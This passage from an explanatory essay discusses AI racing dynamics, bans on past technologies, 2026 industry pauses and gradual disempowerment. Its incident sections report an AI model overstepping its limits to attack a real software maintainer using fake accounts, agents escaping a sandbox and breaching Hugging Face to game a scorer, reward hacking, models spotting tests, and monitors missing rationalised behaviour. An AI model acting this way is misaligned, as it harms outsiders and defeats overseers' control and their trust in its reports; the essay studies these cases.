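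The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance alone could produce Merton's pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, then on average two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases and three people in 61. Merton had counted 179 discoveries made independently by two people and 51 made by three. But on average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. A long list of simultaneous inventions is therefore compatible with a world that misses over a third of what it could have discovered in the same period. Someone may make those discoveries later, so the model supports the claim that a discovery is inevitable in the long run much better than the claim that it will come by a particular date.

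The lists also record only what happened when many people were free to try. They show that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but not what would have happened if every country had banned work on telephones, because none did. Far fewer people can step in when somebody drops out of AI development, because training a leading model takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, whereas Bell and Gray needed a workshop.

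Even when an invention is bound to come, its form may depend on who has influence. Household refrigerators could have run on gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric models to the electric power industry's influence over consumers. This example doesn't show that people could have done without refrigerators. Similarly, the LessWrong forum post *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency.

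### How competition selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave determinism a clearer mechanism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism, in his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*. Societies adopt or reject technologies for many reasons, including religion, taste and the interests of the powerful. But they also compete militarily and economically, and those whose choices leave them weaker lose wars or markets, or copy their stronger rivals before that happens. Technologies that confer power therefore spread over time, even if hardly anyone chose them for that reason.

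Dafoe uses this to reconcile determinists with historians who see human choices everywhere. Their observations can both be correct because they are made at different scales. Someone who studies one factory over five years will see managers, unions and engineers arguing over real alternatives, while someone who compares continents over five centuries will see that the surviving states all have guns and railways.

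Japan's rulers, for example, tightly controlled the making of firearms for more than two hundred years, starting in the seventeenth century. They could do this because they had ended the civil wars at home and kept most foreigners out. After American steam warships arrived in 1853, Japan bought and built modern weapons within a few decades.

Competition doesn't make every technology inevitable. The pressure to adopt one is strong when rivals compete fiercely, the technology gives a large advantage, and the competition lasts long enough to eliminate those who go without it. A company can fall six weeks behind and stay in business, and a country can forgo a useless weapon without losing anything. AI looks hard to forgo because many governments and investors believe it will give a large advantage.

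### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Game theory can show how two competitors end up racing even though both would prefer not to. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can each race or hold back. In each cell of the table, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing in either case, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither side is greedy or mistaken.

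But the result depends on the payoffs, which people can change. If a government fines any laboratory that races by 2 points, racing yields 2 against a cautious rival and −1 against a racing one. Holding back is then better in both cases, as it would be with any fine above 1 point. One government can impose such a fine on companies in its own country, but no institution can reliably impose one on both the United States and China.

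Repeated rounds can also help laboratories hold back. Let δ be the chance that another round follows each round, and suppose that each laboratory holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Holding back has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − δ), while racing now has one of 4 + δ/(1 − δ), so holding back is at least as good when δ is at least one third. If the laboratories expect the winner of the current round to dominate for good, δ is close to zero and the threat of later retaliation does little to deter racing. Belief in an approaching singularity can therefore make the race harder to stop.

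A belief in danger has the opposite effect. If a laboratory that races ahead alone might lose control of what it builds, winning the race could be worth 2 instead of 4. A then wants to do whatever B does. If p is the chance that B holds back, holding back gives A an average of 3p and racing gives it 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back when p is above one half. This version needs no fine, but each side needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back.

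### Why more teams and more information can raise the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's s. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than skipping precautions does.

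Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is dse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has now added d to the risk of disaster, an expected cost of d/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

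s = μ/(ne)

If teams know only their own capability, each chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses s = (lead over the second team)/e. In all three cases, s cannot exceed 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster calculated from these formulas for full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
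|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Extra teams raise the danger because cutting corners improves each team's chances as much as before, while the team is less likely to win and so run the extra risk. Information about rivals also raises the danger, because a leader who knows that a rival is close will skip precautions that would use up the lead. In a near tie, the winner takes almost no precautions. Complete ignorance is always the safest case in the model, but which of the other two cases is worse depends on the values used.

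The model leaves out laws and agreements and assumes the race happens only once. Its percentages are illustrations. But even in this model, the teams can make disaster less likely by reducing their enmity. With five teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, halving enmity cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Companies could reduce enmity by sharing the profits from whatever the winner builds, or control over it.

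The information in the model is about capability. Knowing about a rival's precautions could have the opposite effect, because a laboratory that can see its rival holding back has less reason to race, as in the version of the two-player game where winning alone is dangerous. So it matters whether companies agree to disclose their capabilities or their precautions.

### Technologies that people have held back

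Some bans have succeeded, so not every possible technology is unstoppable. The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted ozone-destroying chemicals, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, and countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, and richer members paid for poorer ones to switch. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell the replacements. Scientists could detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell again after the discovery.

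Human cloning is a different case. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005. Still, no one is confirmed to have cloned a child, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018.

These cases refute the claim that people will always build whatever they can. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's argument, because neither technology gave a country much power over its rivals.

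| | CFCs | Human cloning | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a good substitute? | Yes, after some development | Usually, in other fertility treatment | Only in part, since older models do less |
| How much can a rule-breaker gain? | Little | Little | Possibly a great deal |
| Do governments agree on the harm? | Broadly | Broadly | No |
| Can outsiders detect a breach? | Yes, by sampling the air | Sometimes | They can find large data centres but not see what runs inside |

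CFCs and cloning both met the first three conditions, which AI largely does not. Like CFCs, AI does have the advantage that few companies can make the most advanced products. Regulators also have something physical to look for. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy and said that tracking computing power and energy use could help it.

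Two treaties from 1972 are more relevant to a technology that confers power. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that both superpowers had reason to want. Each side could watch the other's sites by satellite, and the treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Rivals can evidently give up a military advantage for decades, but they need a way to check on each other, and the agreement may end when one of them no longer finds it useful.

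### Anthropic and OpenAI try to slow down

In September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies began to call for restraint while still competing, which directly tests Vinge's claim. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

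Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

One company can carry out only part of his plan alone. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would require cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and some of that cooperation would need government support because of legal obstacles. A worldwide arrangement would require China to take part.

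Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the idea, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

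Two of the companies then delayed work on their models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. The pause followed an AI agent's escape from a closed training environment, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

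Six weeks is a substantial delay by the industry's standards. Amodei puts the leading American companies no more than a few months apart, and the Chinese ones generally six to twelve months behind. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, or about a quarter of a six-month lead over China. But Anthropic's smaller internal research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out.

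Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require an initial 60 to 90 days, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait might work because it would set a minimum length for each round of the feedback loop. However fast training gets, a 90-day wait allows only about four rounds a year, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. Neither stops a company from improving its methods with the models it already has.

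OpenAI published its proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They announced no new pause. As Constantin notes, they also don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI had already suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of AI capability in 2023, but three years later there is still no agreement.

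OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that companies' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores because they come from its internal code.

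In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, publishing scores like these could make matters worse, because rivals would learn how close the race is. But no one can enforce a threshold without some such measure. Evaluators inside the companies would provide information about precautions instead. OpenAI says it currently makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards. However, the evaluators may see less than the companies first suggested. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says the laboratories have not delivered full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

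### What rivals and governments did next

Google brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and Anthropic released new versions of Claude on 9 November. These releases show that supporting a slowdown in September did not stop anyone from selling better models in November. They don't show how rivals responded to Anthropic's delay, because they came before Anthropic announced it.

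Anthropic's delay is a small counterexample to the two-player game, in which a player who holds back alone gets the worst outcome. One explanation is that caution also benefits the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top". OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators fits his account, but admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a delay. Companies may also be cautious to avoid liability. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told them that a damaging cyberattack by their products would expose them to massive liability, as reported in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

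Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that this encourages others to run both races. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field. He also accepts part of Vinge's argument, calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

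Sacks's main reply to the companies was "go ahead". He wrote that if their unreleased models frightened them, they could slow down without anyone's permission. Permission isn't enough for a single company because it faces a prisoner's dilemma. It wants its rivals to slow down too, and only a government can make them.

Washington has so far declined to do that. On 29 September, six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is not legally enforceable, and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Congress and many states are drafting stricter rules. Dave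 Karpf, a critic of the industry, supports such rules because he thinks companies can't be trusted to set their own pace. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the risks. Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither country agreed to slow down. China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The ministry had some reason for suspicion, because his essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips from China.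 Asking a rival to cooperate while trying to keep it behind is likely to raise what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity.

Trump's position doesn't fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer mutual restraint to a race. He said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading by at least a year and intended to stay ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he prefers a race he expects to win to a slowdown by both sides, then he is choosing to race, not being forced to by competition. The model of the race also suggests that he draws the wrong conclusion from that lead, since a leader who is a year ahead has room for more precautions than one who is a week ahead.

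Mowshowitz similarly wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Competition is the main obstacle only for someone who says yes, and verification and penalties might overcome it.

Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if the company's progress on safety and security is not good enough by January. A longer delay while competitors train larger models would be much stronger evidence against Vinge's view than the six-week delay is.

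## When AI systems, not their users, shape the result

Competition limits people's choices by setting them against one another. Another objection to the claim that the outcome depends on human choices is that some AI systems make choices too. Vinge made this point when he remarked that humans are not the tools of rabbits. Rabbits affect what farmers do, since farmers put up fences to keep them out, but they don't decide what the farm is for. "It depends on how we use it" makes sense for a hammer or a homework chatbot, but much less sense for a machine that has its own aims and can outmanoeuvre the people who try to use it.

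### Tools and agents

A tool affects the world through its user's decisions. A navigation app works out a route, and the driver decides whether to take the turn. An agent chooses its own steps and carries them out. A self-driving car is in between, because it decides which turns to take after the passenger picks the destination. The same language model can act much like a tool when it answers one question, and more like an agent when a company gives it a goal, internet access and several days to work.

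Here, a system has an aim if it keeps adjusting its actions to bring about some result. This does not require consciousness or feelings, and it is also what lets forecasters predict an outcome from a goal. An agent can have an aim and still be perfectly obedient, if its aim is to do what its user asked. So the objection to the claim that the outcome depends on human choices requires misalignment, where the system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

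People could avoid the problem by building only tools, but agents are more useful. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that AI agents will outperform systems that wait for a person to approve each step, and will also learn faster because they can choose their own experiments. Companies now sell agents, which largely supports his argument.

People could also confine the agent. The engineer Eric Drexler thought they could lock up superhuman machines and safely examine what they produced. Vinge disagreed, and asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, the prisoner gets a year of thinking time for every 32 seconds outside. This is a good argument against relying on a flawed lock, because the prisoner would have plenty of time to find the flaws. But it doesn't apply to a lock without flaws,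 and Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. The theory of misalignment is an attempt to explain why an AI might want to escape.

### How training can produce aims that nobody chose

Developers train a language model by giving it many tasks, scoring what it does, and adjusting billions of numbers inside it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They don't code its aims in directly. The scoring program, or grader, receives the model's answer and sometimes its written reasoning, but not its aims.

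Models with different aims can get the same score in training. A model that tries to write working code and a model that tries to satisfy the grader behave identically as long as only working code satisfies the grader, so training does not favor either aim. The two aims lead to different behavior when the model meets a situation that training did not cover. This happened with an agent that learned to hoard keys when its developers wanted it to open chests.

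Sometimes the score used to train an AI system rewards something other than what its designers want. OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the course, because the points rewarded hitting targets. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is especially likely on tasks that have no legitimate solution.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a solved task and takes away F points when it catches cheating. If cheating escapes notice with probability p, its average score is

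p − (1 − p)F

An honest attempt scores q on average, where q is the chance of solving the task honestly. On an ordinary task where q is 0.8, a trick that works 5% of the time scores worse on average, even without a penalty. On an impossible task q is zero, so the same trick scores better on average unless the penalty F is above 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Training strengthens whatever scored better, so a modest number of impossible tasks can teach a model to cheat when it gets stuck. The developer can raise the penalty, improve the grader, or give points to a model that correctly reports that a task is impossible.

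In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a much stronger conclusion, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They mainly compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which taste good and supply almost no energy. They expect training to leave a superintelligence with preferences just as loosely connected to what its developers rewarded. The world that best satisfied those preferences would almost certainly have no people in it, and the machine would be able to create it. Developers could not learn from their first failure with such a machine, because no one would survive it.

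William MacAskill, who himself expects an intelligence explosion, reviewed the book and criticised its argument. He argues that developers, unlike evolution, can test a model in a huge variety of situations, including ones invented to bring out bad behaviour, and can look inside it. He also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares move too quickly from imperfect aims to catastrophic ones. An AI whose aims differ somewhat from ours might still care about people, or might prefer a safe bargain to a risky attempt to take over.

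Paul Christiano, a former head of language-model alignment at OpenAI, answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He thought that animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection. He wrote that humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the range of situations people now face, although the method might fail at abilities far beyond ours.

These replies cast more doubt on the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion than on the worry behind it. Training will plausibly produce some unintended aims, but much more would have to happen for those aims to lead to extinction. Christiano's comparison, however, assumes that the breeder can recognise friendliness, and a breeder who is sometimes fooled will also select for animals that are good at fooling him.

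### Two incidents in July 2026

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave a hacking exercise to Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

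Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If this was an honest mistake, the incident is weak evidence of the model's aims. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it was by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about its target. When asked, it usually answered, after about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When allowed to carry on with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run.

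The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* presents this as a model ignoring warnings, which is fair for the evidence about the maintainer. The model attacked much less often, in three of 25 runs, when the researchers also added a section telling it not to. That is still too many, but the result suggests that Mythos 5 responded more to instructions than to facts about who would get hurt.

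Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument the model made about whether the maintainer was real, and every one favoured the conclusion that he or she was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Unbiased errors should have favoured each conclusion some of the time. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they had no access to the details of the model's training and could not confirm it.

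They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
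| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in Anthropic's own replay, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Better training may explain the improvement. But the newer models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently outside one, and the researchers could not separate this explanation from better training.

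A low score can also mislead because it doesn't show the model's reasons. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The OpenAI incident involved many more agents. In early July, the company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, with weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but they found a way to leave one another messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, identified 1,200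 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI did not find out for about a week.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident, as the scoring formula suggests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board were among them. Increasingly elaborate cheating had also appeared and been reinforced during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI thinks this may have carried over into the tests.

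The agents had worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked. METR and Redwood found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could make their answers look legitimate. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to pass.

Copies of the same model behaved very differently, so a hidden aim in the model is too simple an explanation. Some copies gave up their own tasks to gather access for the group, while others called the attack unethical and left. One agent stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted a go-ahead. Its conduct depended on what other agents wrote, and this influence makes a large group of agents harder to predict than tests of one agent would suggest.

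### Were these human failures?

Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Hugging Face attack did not show an AI setting its own goals. The models were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. On this view, both incidents are failures of human governance, because people made bad choices about tasks, access and safeguards.

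Different choices would have made the incidents far less likely. AISI could have turned off internet access, and no longer leaves it on by default. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on the same test. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board in late May, but the people who handled the first security problem in July did not grasp what it meant.

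Vinge's comparison also leaves out that rabbits did not design the farmer, while people decide how to train an AI, what to connect it to and whether to build it at all.

The reply is weaker than it seems, however, because developers and testers, not users, made the choices that mattered. People can also be responsible for an outcome they no longer control, as a driver who falls asleep is to blame for the crash. OpenAI itself described the agents' conduct as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

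Safeguards also have to work an enormous number of times. Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of causing an incident in each run, and that better safeguards make this 100 times smaller, or 0.1%. If a company then does 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one incident is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

The figures are invented, but large companies run far more than a thousand agents. OpenAI had tested the closed environment its agents ran in, but they escaped through flaws nobody had known about.

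Jackson's reply depends entirely on people being able to shut the agents down once they noticed. Monitoring may get harder if models reason their way to convenient conclusions. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the conduct in AISI's test immediately, according to The Indian Express. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made the behaviour look justified.

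Someone could still call any disaster caused by AI a human failure, since people built the AI. The claim that the outcome depends on human choices would then be true whatever happens, but it would be about whether and how people should build AI, rather than how they use it.

### Losing influence while every system obeys

People could also lose control without any misaligned system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that firms, states and cultures serve people partly because of laws and votes, and partly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill all of these roles, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

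Governments need people's cooperation, which limits their power even without a constitutional rule. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within days, partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building, whereas an army of obedient machines would have. Governments also depend on workers for taxes. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on work, brought in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024. A government that raised its money from a few owners of data centres would have much less to lose from a general strike.

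Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, described the economic part of the process in a lecture that the company published as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views are his own. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than people can, even people assisted by AI. If human involvement only slows the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. For example, if the machines finish a round of work in one hour and a manager takes 24 hours to approve it, dropping the approval makes the company 25 times faster. A competitor that keeps its manager falls behind, so a rule that a human must always check the work survives only if everyone has to follow it.

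The effect on culture is less direct. People now make most stories, arguments and customs, and a custom that badly harms the people who hold it tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues expect this check to weaken as AI produces and selects more of what spreads. They also expect the three processes to reinforce one another, since rich firms can influence laws, and laws and culture can make further automation seem normal.

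In this scenario, people use AI as they wish at every step. A firm automates its accounts, a ministry automates its case files, and a lonely man talks to a chatbot. Each decision may be sensible, but nobody decides on their combined effect. The outcome depends on how humanity uses AI, but no individual user could change it by choosing differently.

One objection is that AI might never replace human work so completely. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because computing power is limited and its owners will use it where its advantage is greatest. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because time she spends typing is time she can't spend on legal work. The economics is sound, but it doesn't guarantee a high wage. If computing power becomes cheap enough, a machine could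 do the secretary's work for less than she needs to live on.

Pensioners are a harder case for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. They do little paid work, yet in rich democracies the state gives them large sums and politicians court their votes, so economic usefulness is evidently not the only source of political power. But pensioners live among children, neighbours and officials who expect to grow old themselves and whom the state still needs. Nobody has seen a democracy in which almost no citizen is economically necessary.

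Oil states are the closest precedent for what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because a government that lives on oil money needs little from its citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government across 113 countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after following countries over much longer periods and finding that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If Haber and Menaldo are right, institutions that are already strong may survive when a government comes to need less from its citizens. But even the worst oil state is a mild version of the scenario, because it still needs people to serve as police and soldiers.

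People could also ask obedient AI to warn them when they are losing influence and to organise a response. This is perhaps the best reason for optimism about the slow route, because earlier societies had no such help.

But each system would obey its own user. A firm's AI would help the firm automate, and good advice does not get anyone out of the race to automate, because only a rule that applies to everyone can stop it.

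### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should deliberately give up control to AI, an idea critics call "handoverism". Axios reported that executives at Anthropic's rivals were pushing back against a view they considered common inside the company, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls this framing uncharitable at best, because anyone who has an AI agent write software already lets it make some decisions.

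Amodei rejected the charge in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. Amodei called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and compared it to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he wrote, people should not trade away self-determination for efficiency. Mowshowitz finds that this matches Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest he found to the opposite view was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that Amodei did not deliver.

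Amodei distinguishes governing the world from doing particular jobs, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug from start to finish. He favours much of this automation but would slow some uses down to give workers time to adapt, and Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

The distinction is clear in the easy cases, but Kulveit and colleagues deny that it holds in aggregate. Ball's company hands over particular jobs one at a time until humans no longer make any decisions. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon similarly says that organisations in his industry, whatever their original goal, end up working to bring AI about faster and giving more of themselves to it. If that is right, a leader can preside over a handover while sincerely opposing it.

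Opponents of a handover have not agreed on what to do instead. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in charge by using trusted AI to monitor other AI and keep it too weak to endanger the world. He thinks people will fail at this on the present path and quickly lose control. His plan requires a cap on how fast AI advances, and according to Mowshowitz, he does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

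Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids handing control to AI without leading to something at least as bad. He argues that once superintelligence exists, even if it is aligned, there would be strong pressure to hand over control, because every known alternative looks worse. This may underrate institutions, which have sometimes kept slower human procedures for the sake of legitimacy, as courts do when they use juries instead of a quicker panel of judges. But the comparison is limited, because a country doesn't lose a war or a market by keeping juries.

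Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has proposed the more modest step of having companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. These reports would let people outside the companies see how far a handover had gone, though they would not stop it.

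## How to choose when the consequences cannot be foreseen

Every proposal for keeping people in control of AI, from reporting rules to a cap on superintelligence, depends on somebody being able to tell roughly what it would lead to. If the strong unpredictability claim is true, nobody can. As Bostrom pointed out in 1998, people would then have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate how their present actions would affect what follows. They would have no more reason to campaign for safer AI than for more dangerous AI.

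Bostrom's argument shows that nobody can consistently hold the strong claim and also urge people to choose wisely for the sake of what comes after the singularity. People who hold the claim could still have other reasons to choose carefully, such as honesty or the welfare of people living before the singularity. The argument doesn't show that the strong claim is false, because a claim can be both discouraging and true. Bostrom rejected the strong claim because he thought people could predict some things with reasonable confidence, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

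### Dependence and steering

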